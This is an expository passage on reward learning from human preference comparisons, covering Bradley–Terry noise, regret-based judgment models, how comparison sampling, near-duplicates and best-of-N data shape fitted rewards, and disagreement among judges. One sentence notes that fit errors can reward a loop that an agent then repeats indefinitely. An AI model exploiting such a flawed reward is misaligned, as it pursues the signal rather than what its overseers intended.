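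### Why noisy comparisons reveal more

Judges who make mistakes are more informative than judges who never do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example that explains why in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. A safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky action has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. A judge who never errs will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the win is 11 or 9. But the risky action averages 0.5 if the win is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so perfect answers to every comparison don't reveal which action is better.

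A Bradley–Terry judge sometimes picks the worse result, and does so more often when the gap between the rewards is small. This judge would prefer the safe result to the win about twice in 100,000 comparisons if the win's reward were 11, and about 12 times if it were 9. With unlimited data, the learner can measure that error rate and calculate the win's reward from it. The two cases are easier to tell apart if all the rewards are a tenth as large, because the error rates are then 25% and 29%.

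Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, and an error rate cannot be estimated from a single label. A neural network can combine labels from similar pairs, but its estimates then depend on which pairs it treats as similar.

The extra information also comes entirely from the assumed form of the noise. Suppose that judges prefer a good result to a safe one in 75% of comparisons, and the safe one to a bad one in 99.9%. On the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, the gaps in reward are 1.10 and 6.91. If the judges' errors follow a normal distribution instead, the gaps are 0.67 and 3.09. Compared with the safe result, a gamble with an 85% chance of the good result and a 15% chance of the bad one is worth 0.85 × 1.10 − 0.15 × 6.91 = −0.10 on the logistic curve and 0.85 × 0.67 − 0.15 × 3.09 = 0.11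 on the normal one. The same comparisons therefore favor the safe result under the logistic model and the gamble under the normal one.

Sometimes the data can settle which curve is right. The gap between the good and bad results must be the sum of the other two gaps, so the bad result would beat the good one 33 times in 100,000 under the logistic curve and 8 times under the normal curve. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that, in general, this kind of consistency determines the rewards up to a constant for each prompt and one positive scale, even when nobody knows the curve, if judges compare at least three responses to a prompt and the comparisons cover a rich enough range of gaps. Kallus also shows that a developer who has set a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting model needs to know only the rewards to this extent. But the result assumes that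 choices depend on a difference between rewards, and the strengths of 6, 2 and 1 for the responses A, B and C fitted the same choices with ratios.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) is more pessimistic. It assumes that the log-odds of a judge's choice are the gap in reward multiplied by the judge's attention to that pair, plus a *default*, the judge's lean when paying no attention. If one answer wins 75% of the time, the log-odds are 1.10. This could come from a gap of 1.10 with full attention and no default, or from a gap of −1 with full attention and a default of 2.10, in which case the judge's considered view favours the answer that usually loses. With suitable defaults, any reward fits the data. If there are no defaults but attention can vary from pair to pair, any reward that puts each compared pair in the right order fits, so the data reveal no more than noiseless comparisons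 would. Neither a larger reward model nor more labels of the same kind would help.

That result allows a separate default for every pair, which is a permissive assumption. A developer who suspects that judges favour whichever answer comes first can swap the order and measure the bias. A bias towards confident or well-formatted answers would be harder to separate from a real preference for them.

One way around the problem is to ask people how strong their preferences are. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only choices between answers can always pick the best available model, because choices don't show whether a large improvement on one prompt outweighs small ones on others. They therefore collected more than 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay to replace one answer with another. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error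 than one trained on choices alone. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model had trained on the kind of label used in the test. But if the Bradley–Terry model already recovered the strength of people's preferences from their choices, the advantage should have been small. The payments were hypothetical, so people may have answered less carefully than if they had been spending their own money.

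### When the ambiguity does no harm

Defenders of learned rewards can point out that, for every source except noiseless comparisons, all the rewards the data allow lead to the same optimal policies in that environment (last column of the table), so the learner can pick any of them. This is a good answer to someone who objects only that a learned reward is not unique. Temperature can also be measured on different scales, and a person's values could determine how whole courses of action compare without determining how to spread the reward over the steps.

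But all the candidate rewards must agree for the intended use, and the theorems guarantee this only under two conditions that developers rarely meet. First, the environment must stay the same, because rewards that agree in one environment can disagree in another. Second, the data must be unlimited. The theorems assume that judges compare every pair of answers repeatedly, but a real dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the choice of pairs can affect the fitted reward.

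The learner also needs a correct model of how people produce the data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) treats an incorrect model, or *misspecification*, as a separate problem from ambiguity. A misspecified model can exclude the true reward from the candidates, which ambiguity alone does not do, so the candidates may agree and still be wrong. Skalse argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely free of misspecification, so what matters in practice is how much of it a method can tolerate.

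Whether the inferred preferences must be a person's real ones depends on the purpose. Skalse notes that if people use inverse reinforcement learning to imitate someone, the inferred preferences only have to help with the imitation. If the aim is to find out what the person wants, the preferences must be the real ones. A company that only wants its assistant to write the sort of answers that labellers choose is close to the first case, but if it claims that its reward model represents human values, the second case applies.

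### Choosing with every candidate in mind

Most methods pick one reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every reward that fits the data and making the choice whose worst result across them is least bad. They object that the test of Skalse and colleagues is often hard to check and gives only a yes or no, so a use of the reward fails even if the candidates differ too little to matter.

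For example, suppose somebody has carpeted the coffee robot's stairs, and the learner knows only that the spill penalty is between 0 and 200. If the robot takes the stairs, it loses at most 1.1 compared with the best route, when the penalty is 200. If it takes the ramp, it loses at most 0.9, when the penalty is 0, so the ramp is the robust choice.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with an imaginary person, Alice, and a three-lane road with objects on it. Alice values passing a ball at 0.7, a triangle at 0.2 and a square at 0.1. The learner isn't given these numbers and must estimate how much more Alice values a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The learner has six pieces of feedback: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. Among the rewards that fit all six, the difference ranges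 from −0.62 to 1.02.

The Rob-ReL algorithm finds the two extremes and returns their midpoint, 0.2, which is off by at most 0.82. A learner that picked a candidate arbitrarily could be off by 1.64. The range includes 0, so the six pieces of feedback don't determine which policy Alice prefers. In this case, the calculation is mainly useful for showing that the developer should collect more feedback before relying on the answer.

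The robust choice of a reward function may lie outside the set of candidates, because a reward that is not very far from any candidate can still be one that the feedback rules out. Such a reward could be a sensible basis for a decision, but it would be strange to say it represents what Alice values when it contradicts her own choices. The guarantee also holds only if the true reward is among the candidates, so this method needs a correct model of the judge as much as any other.

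### What the judge is assumed to judge

According to the table, noisy comparisons of fragments determine almost everything about the reward. They would even detect the potential of 10 on the middle state. The original reward is 0 for the single step from start to middle and 0.6 for the single step from start to end, while the shaped reward is 9 and 0.6, so the ranking of the two steps reverses. But this assumes that judges add up the rewards inside the fragment and ignore what comes next. A person who knew that the middle leads to a reward of 1 might well prefer to go there under either function.

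Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a fragment by its *regret*, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. The regret of a step is the best average return available from the present state minus the best average return still available after choosing that action. The chance of preferring one fragment to another is then

P(first preferred to second) = σ(regret of second − regret of first)

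They illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car drives towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car avoids an imminent crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total reward because only the second includes any damage. Most people would presumably prefer the second, as the regret model predicts.

The assumed model of human judgment also changes what comparisons can identify. Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons of fragments of equal length determine which policies are optimal, even without noise. In the gamble above, if the win is 11, the risky action is the right decision, so a judge who goes by regret ranks it above the safe one even when it loses. If the win is 9, the judge ranks it below the safe one. The judge's answers therefore distinguish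 the two cases, which noiseless comparisons of total reward could not do.

By contrast, they show that judgements of total reward can fail to determine the optimal policies in three situations. First, there may be no noise, as in the gamble. Second, a task may take different lengths of time. Suppose an agent gets −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, so it should get there as quickly as possible. If we add 2 to every step, the agent gets 1 per step and should avoid the goal for ever. Comparing fragments of equal length would not reveal this change, because their totals rise by the same amount. The theorem about noisy comparisons of fragments avoids this problem because it lets judges compare fragments of different lengths, including empty ones. Third, if every fragment is a single step, the comparisons contain no information about the discount factor, which can also affect which policy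 is best.

The regret model identifies more about the reward because it assumes the judge knows what the best decision would have been. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less plausible where people lack expertise. Those are often the tasks for which a developer would most like to learn a reward and have the machine do the planning.

To see how people judge behavior, the researchers taught volunteers a game in which a delivery van gains and loses money on a grid, then asked them to compare short clips of it. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for a coin flip. Rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often when samples were small, but both models did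 well with large samples. These people considered more than total reward, but the regret model's advantage is modest and comes from one simple game whose rewards the researchers had taught them.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox and colleagues find that it is often harmless for a learner to assume that people judge by total reward when they really judge by regret. The fitted "reward" for each step is then the negative of its regret. In the three-state example, the two steps through the middle have no regret, and the direct step falls short of the best route by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the learner would assign rewards of 0, 0 and −0.3. This is the original reward after potential shaping, with each state's potential set to the best return available from it, so the best policy is unchanged.

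But the step that had a reward of 1 now has a reward of 0, and the rewards now measure how far an action falls short of the best one available in that environment instead of how good a result is. Errors in the fit can also give a positive total reward to a loop that brings the agent back to where it started, and the agent may then repeat that loop indefinitely.

Knox and colleagues point out that the usual training of chat assistants allows two interpretations of a reply's score. In a long conversation, the score could measure the immediate quality of the reply, or how good a choice it was given where the conversation might go. Labels for single replies do not show which of these the labeller had in mind.

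*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) uses another model, in which people choose by adding the reward they see to the reward they expect afterwards, and their expectations may be wrong. It shows that if people do choose this way, a learner could infer their goals whatever they believe.

Developers can also influence which preference model people follow. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to move people towards a chosen model without changing the rewards they were working from. Showing people the total reward or the regret of each clip made their choices conform closely to the corresponding model, and so did training them to apply it. Rewording the question worked for some models in some settings. When people had to apply their training to a new task, it failed for one of the models, perhaps because the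 training was tiring. A developer who fitted a single preference model to the answers of two differently trained groups could therefore infer different rewards even if both groups were pursuing the same one.

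## How the choice of comparisons shapes the fitted reward

A company training a reward model has to choose which pairs of answers to pay judges to compare. Suppose two companies hire the same judges and collect unlimited labels, but show the judges the pairs in different proportions. If the two reward models come out the same, sampling matters only because real datasets are small. Otherwise, collecting more labels in the same proportions will not remove the difference.

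### The loss as an average over pairs

Pukdee and colleagues settle much of this by rewriting the Bradley–Terry loss. They separate two features of a dataset. The *comparison distribution* is how often each pair of answers appears, whichever one wins. The *win rate* is how often one answer of a pair appears as the winner when the two appear together. With unlimited data, the loss equals a constant plus a positive multiple of

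average over compared pairs of D(p, q), where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here p is a pair's actual win rate and q is the rate the fitted scores predict. D is the KL divergence of the predicted rate from the actual one, which is zero when the two match and grows as the prediction gets worse. The average weights each pair by its probability under the comparison distribution.

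Suppose the reward model can represent a set of scores that reproduces every win rate. With those scores, D is zero for every pair, so its average is zero under any weighting. The best fit therefore predicts the right win rate for every pair in the data, however often each pair appears. For example, suppose A beats B three times in four and B beats C two times in three. A company that asked about A and B a thousand times as often as about B and C would still, with unlimited labels, get scores of 1.79 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C.

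This recovery theorem covers only the pairs that judges compared. If the win rates of the other pairs also follow the Bradley–Terry model, the scores will be right for any two answers linked by a chain of comparisons, such as A and C when each was compared with B.

When no available set of scores reproduces all the win rates, every fit gets some pairs wrong, and the comparison distribution determines how much each error counts in the fit. The premise that the choice of comparisons affects the fitted reward therefore depends on how often real win rates don't have Bradley–Terry form, and on how often the reward model is too limited to represent them.

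### A cycle of preferences

Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. One person would rarely choose like this, but a group easily can. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three people each have a consistent ranking, but their majority preferences form this same cycle.

No scores can reproduce the cycle, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. The fit depends on which pairs the company asks about:

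| A–B | B–C | C–A | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | none | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0 |
| none | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 50% | none | 50% | 0.41 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the company never asks people to compare A and C. A win rate of 60% corresponds to a score gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the scores fit both compared pairs exactly. But they also imply that A beats C 69% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. The company could have given B or C the highest score by leaving out a different pair.

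Even when every pair is compared, the fitted reward depends on how often each comparison appears. If one comparison in ten is between C and A, the model predicts that A beats C 61% of the time, even with unlimited data on all three pairs. The model gives the highest reward to the answer that loses the rarest comparison.

Scores of 0.81, 0.41 and 0 for A, B and C have a divergence of zero on A–B and B–C, and 0.181 on C–A. Equal scores have a divergence of 0.020 on every pair. If the data contains no C–A comparisons, the unequal scores fit better. If the three pairs are equally common, the equal scores fit better, because their average divergence is 0.020, compared with 0.060 for the unequal scores.

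These judges have no favourite, so any answer may reasonably be ranked first. But the model also makes a false prediction about A and C, which reinforcement learning would use to push the assistant from C towards A. Sampling can also reverse the order of two answers when the judges' preferences don't form a cycle. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two equal groups of judges disagree about three answers, and raising one answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

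### Near-copies of an answer

A developer can change the comparison distribution unintentionally. Language models often write several versions of the same answer, and each version is compared separately with other answers. Suppose the company compares A, B and C equally often, so that their scores are equal, and then adds a close paraphrase of B. A is now compared with two answers that it usually beats and one that it usually loses to. If all the pairs are again equally common, A's score rises to 0.10 above B's and 0.20 above C's, even though nobody's opinion of A has changed.

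Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit, with a small penalty on large scores, is not robust to such near-copies. In their case study, a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three kinds of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model trained on the original set gave its highest average score to descriptions that stressed romance. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions and retrained the model, those that stressed art scored highest on average.

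One proposal is to weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Adding a paraphrase then divides the original answer's weight between the two, and the fitted reward hardly changes. In the case study, the weighted fit gave each topic roughly the same score with and without the copies.

This removes the effect of how many versions a model happened to write, but somebody still has to decide what counts as close and what the range of possible answers is. Procaccia and colleagues used another model to represent each text numerically, and got similar results for several choices of the range. They add that one constructed case does not show how common harmful duplication is in real datasets.

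### A model that cannot represent the judges' scores

The choice of pairs can also affect the fitted reward when the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) examine direct preference optimisation (DPO), which computes the reward from the language model's own probabilities. A language model cannot adjust the probability of every possible text independently, so it can represent only some reward functions. They prove that DPO picks the reward function whose predicted win rates diverge least from the judges' win rates, with each pair weighted by how often it appears.

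The example has three answers with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The model has a single adjustable parameter, t. Apart from a constant, it gives the best answer a reward of −t, the middle one t and the worst 0, so it can raise the best answer's reward only by lowering the middle one's.

If 90% of the comparisons are between the middle and worst answers, and the other two pairs make up 5% each, the best fit has t = 0.60. This correctly puts the middle answer above the worst but puts the best answer last. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit has t = −0.43 and the best answer comes first. The switch happens when comparisons of the middle and worst answers reach about 65% of the data. Above that share, training makes the policy worse than the one it started from, as measured by the judges' own rewards.

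This happens even though the labels are unlimited and the starting policy writes each answer a third of the time, so neither scarce data nor poor coverage is the cause. But a one-parameter model is an extreme case. Modern language models have billions of parameters, and a separate reward model need not share the policy's limits. Gopalan and colleagues reply that possible texts vastly outnumber parameters, so a language model typically cannot represent the true reward.

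They also tested a remedy that adds extra variables to the fit, one for each answer in the training data, to absorb what the policy cannot represent. They trained the open model Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on a different one, RewardBench 2. With the extra variables, accuracy rose by 32% relative to the starting model, compared with 14% for ordinary DPO. That fits their explanation, though the variables might help for other reasons, such as absorbing mistakes in the labels.

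### Rewards as ratios of winners to losers

In all these cases, the judges determined the win rates and the developer chose only how often each pair appeared. But developers also decide how to construct the pairs, which can change the win rates.

Suppose a developer draws each winner from one distribution of answers, p₊, and each loser independently from another, p₋. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model then fits exactly, and that the reward is

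r(y) = log( p₊(y) / p₋(y) )

plus a constant for each prompt. To see why, take two answers y and y′. The data show y as the winner and y′ as the loser with probability p₊(y) p₋(y′), and the other way round with probability p₊(y′) p₋(y). The logarithm of the ratio between these is r(y) − r(y′), which is what the Bradley–Terry model requires.

The proof doesn't depend on why an answer was labeled a winner. Some developers take the winners from a strong model and the losers from a weak one, without asking anybody to compare them. Suppose the strong model uses bullet points in 60% of its answers and the weak one in 20%, and the answers differ in no other way. The reward for bullet points is log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 and the reward for plain paragraphs is log(0.4/0.8) = −0.69. A policy trained on this reward would learn to use bullet points even though nobody had expressed a preference for them.

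Independence between winner and loser guarantees that a Bradley–Terry model fits the dataset, but the model can also fit without it. If the judges' choices really follow the Bradley–Terry model, it will fit even though the same comparison determines both the winner and the loser. Pukdee and colleagues are more worried about datasets in which someone creates each winner by editing its loser. Each winner then closely resembles its own loser, and the model may not fit, in which case the fitted reward again depends on how often each pair appears.

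### Picking the best of several answers

In *best-of-N* sampling, a common way to build preference data, a model writes N answers, a judge picks the best as the winner, and the developer takes the loser from the rest. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out which reward a model learns from this data. They start with a simpler version in which the developer samples a new answer from the model as the loser, so that the log-ratio formula applies.

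Take N = 2 and a judge who never makes a mistake. Let F be the probability that a random answer from the model is no better than y, and F⁻ the probability that it is strictly worse. The better of two answers is y with probability F² − (F⁻)², because both must be no better than y and they must not both be worse. The model writes y with probability F − F⁻. The ratio of the two is F + F⁻, so

r(y) = log(F + F⁻)

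Suppose two companies ask the same judge to compare bad, middling and good answers. One uses a weak model whose answers are 80% bad, 10% middling and 10% good. The other uses a strong model whose answers are 10% bad, 10% middling and 80% good.

| Answer | F + F⁻, weak model | Reward, weak model | F + F⁻, strong model | Reward, strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
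| Middling | 1.7 | 0.53 | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| Good | 1.9 | 0.64 | 1.2 | 0.18 |

Both rewards rank the answers correctly, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that this holds for any N and any model. A company that uses the reward only to pick the best of several drafts can therefore use either one.

Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between rewards. Suppose an assistant can answer a hard question cautiously, which always gives a middling answer, or boldly, which gives a good or a bad answer with equal probability. On average, caution earns 0.53 and boldness 0.21 with data from the weak model, but −1.20 and −1.06 with data from the strong model. The two companies would therefore train opposite habits even though they used the same judge.

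The recovery theorem still holds here, since each reward model reproduces the win rates in its data perfectly. But those win rates differ from the judge's. The judge always prefers a good answer to a middling one, while the good answer wins only 53% of such pairs in the weak model's dataset and 80% in the strong model's. This happens because the developer draws the loser independently of the winner, so a middling answer that beat a bad one can be recorded as beating a good one.

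Such a reward describes how an answer compares with what the model that wrote the answers usually writes. If the developer trains that same model on the reward with a penalty of β = 1, the new policy multiplies the probability of each answer by F + F⁻. This gives exactly the distribution of the better of two answers, which is a reasonable target. The reward is a good guide for small improvements to that model, but the gaps between its values don't measure how much people care.

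In practice, developers usually take the loser from the same batch as the winner, choosing either a random one of the remaining answers or the worst. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model does not fit these versions exactly. If the judge never errs, the better answer always wins, so the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow, and no finite set of scores fits best. If the scores are bounded, the rewards get closer to those of the simpler versions with independent losers as N increases.

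With N = 2, choosing the loser from the same batch is an ordinary comparison of two answers, and the habits still reverse. Suppose scores must stay between −2 and 2. The best fit gives bad answers −2 and good answers 2 in both datasets, so bold answers score 0 on average. Middling answers get 1.2 with the weak model and −1.2 with the strong one. In the weak model's data, bad answers are compared with middling ones eight times as often as middling answers are compared with good ones, so the fit puts the larger gap between bad and middling. In the strong model's data the ratio is reversed, so the larger gap is between middling and good.

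### Models that take two answers at once

Munos and colleagues propose replacing scores with a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first answer to the second. In the cycle of A, B and C, it can learn that each beats the next 60% of the time. They write that a reward model depends on the distribution of its training data, "whereas a preference model essentially does not."

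A theorem about reward models shows that the fitted reward can depend on which policy writes the answers being compared, even with unlimited data. Suppose both answers in each comparison are drawn independently from a policy π, and let r^π be the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward with unlimited data. If the win rate r^π predicts for some pair of answers y and y′ differs from people's actual win rate, then there is another policy π′, able to write exactly the same answers as π, whose best-fitting reward has a different gap between y and y′.

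The proof relies on the fact that, under the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate against answers from π equals its actual one. The fit can be wrong about individual pairs, but the errors cancel in each answer's average. If we halve the share of every answer except y′ and give the freed share to y′, the match between y and y′ counts for more in y's average. The old scores are wrong about that match, so the errors no longer cancel and the scores have to change. Strictly, this shows that the score gap between y and some answer changes, and that answer may not be y′, but this is enough to show that the reward depends on the sampling.

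The results of Munos and colleagues and of Pukdee and colleagues therefore agree. If people's choices have Bradley–Terry form and the reward model can represent them, the way comparisons are sampled does not affect the fitted reward in the limit of unlimited data, and the condition in Munos and colleagues' theorem is not met. If the choices do not have that form, or the model is too limited to represent them, sampling can change the reward. The general claim that reward models depend on their training distribution is true only in these two cases.

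The advantage of a preference model comes from its flexibility. A network that takes both items in a pair as input can represent any set of win rates, so with enough data it can fit one pair without increasing its error on another. If the network were too small, reducing the error on some pairs would increase it on others, and the result would again depend on how often each pair appears in the data. Munos and colleagues say that a preference model may still depend on the data when the model is approximate or the data are finite, because its accuracy on a pair depends on the amount of data nearby.

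A preference model also learns the win rates in its dataset. If the developer draws the losers independently in the best-of-two procedure, the model will learn from one company's data that good answers beat middling ones 53% of the time, and from the other's that they do so 80% of the time. Taking two answers at once does not correct this.

Developers also need a way to train a policy from pairwise probabilities. Munos and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*. In the cycle, this policy produces A, B and C each a third of the time. Training on the scores in the top row of the table would favour A, which C usually beats.

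Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the Nash method with training on a fitted reward when people disagree. For each method, they measure how many times higher the average benefit to users would be under the best policy within the same distance of the starting model. For the Nash method, this ratio is at worst about half of a number that describes how sharply people's choices respond to differences in benefit. If that number is 10, the best policy could be about five times as good. This guarantee is weak, but it holds however the developer samples the pairs of answers. For training on a fitted reward, the worst case depends on the sampling. If the developer chooses the two answers in a pair together rather than independently, there is no limit on how much better the best policy could be.

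There is less evidence from practice. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had PaLM 2, a large language model, judge the summaries. One version of their method beat a policy trained on a reward model in about 60% of comparisons. They caution against concluding from this that their method is better, since the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality.

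### What limited data add

With a finite dataset, the choice of pairs matters even if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, because it determines how accurately the fit can estimate each score. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity called *connectivity*. For any two reward functions that the reward model could represent, they divide how much the functions disagree on the pairs in the data by how much they disagree on the answers that the developer will later score. Connectivity is the lowest value this ratio takes for any two functions. If it is low, two reward functions can nearly agree on the data but disagree widely on the answers scored later.

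Connectivity is zero for the four medical answers that the word counter fitted perfectly. When connectivity is above zero, more labels help, but the number needed grows as connectivity falls.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this on four public datasets. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each and tested all four models on general-purpose questions from UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time. SHP had much higher connectivity to the test questions than the two datasets that focus on safety, and the model trained on it was right 78% of the time, compared with 74% and 75% for the models trained on the safety datasets. These figures are weak evidence about sampling, though, because the datasets also differ in their judges and prompts.

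The best-of-N paper provides a cleaner test because it uses the same existing reward model as the judge throughout and changes only which answers it judges. In safety data, Pukdee and colleagues found that including more low-scoring answers improved the new reward model's accuracy, while including more high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. In grade-school mathematics, more high-scoring answers also reduced accuracy, and fewer medium-scoring ones improved it. They attribute this pattern to the same effect that separated the two companies. The gap a reward model learns between two answers grows with the share of sampled answers that fall between them. A developer who wants to distinguish harmful answers from acceptable ones should therefore sample many mediocre answers.

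The number of answers per comparison, N, has a similar effect. A larger N widens the gaps between paired answers but makes the pairs less varied, because the winners are nearly always excellent. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. On synthetic data, a large N also helped when the dataset was small, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to ten percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

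More data should reduce errors caused by a small dataset, but not errors caused by the wrong model. Pukdee and colleagues checked this using synthetic comparisons with known true win rates. As they increased the data from 128 comparisons to 131,072, the average error in the predicted win rates fell from 6.9 percentage points to 2.8 when the true rates had Bradley–Terry form, and from 10.2 to 6.6 when they did not. The fitted scores approached the same target in both cases, but only because the researchers had altered the win rates in a way that left the best-fitting scores unchanged for that distribution of comparisons. A different choice of pairs could have changed the target.

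## Disagreement, error and the values behind the labels

The comparisons in a preference dataset usually come from many people, and the standard fitting method treats their choices as noisy measurements of one set of scores. But if these people want different things, there may be no single set of values for the reward to represent. If they want the same thing but misjudge the answers, a reward that fits their choices perfectly will reproduce their mistakes.

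### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judge's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. It can be the judge's identity, the instructions they were following or a lapse of concentration. In the paper's main example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

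Suppose the judges compare three answers. "Essays" gives advice on application essays, "Grant" explains the Pell Grant, and "Both" does both. High-income judges, 60% of the total, rank them Essays, Both, Grant. Low-income judges rank them Both, Grant, Essays. Each judge is consistent. In the pooled data, Essays beats each of the others 60% of the time, and Both always beats Grant. No scores can reproduce this, because Essays' equal win rates against Both and Grant would require those two to have equal scores, and then Both would not always beat Grant.

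Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that judges prefer an answer to the others in the set. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a reward model that can assign any score to any answer, and a small penalty on large scores.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that does not assume uniform sampling. It holds for any distribution from which the developer draws both answers, as long as a best fit with finite scores exists. The best fit matches each answer's average win rate, and the predicted average rises with the answer's score, so the answer with the higher average must have the higher score.

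The average covers whatever answers the developer sampled. The table shows the result when Essays and Both are equally common and only the share of Grant changes. Comparisons of an answer with itself count as ties.

| Share of Grant | Average win rate of Essays | Average win rate of Both | Fitted scores of Essays, Both and Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.5% | 50.5% | 1.49, 1.29, 0 |
| 33.3% | 56.7% | 63.3% | 1.24, 1.55, 0 |

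Essays and Both switch order when Grant makes up a fifth of the sample. The company's assistant learns to leave the grant out below that share and to mention it above it.

Routine data cleaning can have the same effect. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. The fitted reward then ranks answers by how many majority votes they win against other answers, which puts Essays first no matter how common Grant is. Judges can also change the result by lying. With equal shares, the high-income judges would put Essays first if they all claimed to prefer Grant to Both. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts are known to give voters an incentive to lie in this way.

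*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that if every hidden context ranks answer A above answer B, the fitted reward does too, because A beats any other answer at least as often as B does. So with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, sampling can only reverse the ranking of pairs about which people disagree. A reward model fitted to a mixed group could still represent what its members have in common, such as a dislike of insults or made-up facts.

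For contested pairs, a defender might call a Borda count a reasonable summary of what a group wants, because it favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and the rest hate. Critics say it rewards blandness. Unlike in an election, where the list of candidates is fixed, here a language model writes the list. Few developers would say they chose this voting rule or even knew they were using one.

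### How much people care

An alternative is to rank answers by their average benefit to everyone affected. Suppose adding the paragraph about the grant reduces the benefit to each high-income reader by 1 point. If each low-income reader gains 1 point, the average change is −0.2, and if each gains 10, it is 3.4. The low-income judges choose Both over Essays in either case, so the data are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such choices can always rank answers by average benefit.

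They also prove that if hidden context shifts the benefit of every answer by independent random amounts from the same well-behaved distribution, the fitted reward does rank answers by their average benefit. This result covers judges who share values and make random mistakes, but not the grant case, where the paragraph is worth far more to some readers than to others.

Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one score. One version learns a mean and a spread, and another learns the probability of each of several evenly spaced scores. The spread describes disagreement in the data, so it does not shrink to zero as the dataset grows.

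Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The standard used for each comparison is hidden context because it is not included in the reward model's input. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to trick an assistant into misbehaving.

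| Training labels | Type of score | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean of a learned distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Bottom 1% point of the same distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each response by a value near the bottom of its learned distribution, which penalises responses that do badly by either standard. Learning the distribution did not help by itself. The scoring rule makes sense for jailbreaks, but the developer chose it and the judges never endorsed it. On a political question, it would penalise any answer that some group strongly dislikes.

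The rule also needs a trustworthy estimate of the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study the version with a mean and a spread, in which

P(y preferred to y′) = Φ( (mean of y − mean of y′) / √(spread of y² + spread of y′²) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. They prove that comparisons cannot detect a constant added to every mean, or a positive factor that multiplies every mean and every spread. For example, means of 2 and 1 with spreads of 1 give a win rate of 76%, and so do means of 4 and 2 with spreads of 2.

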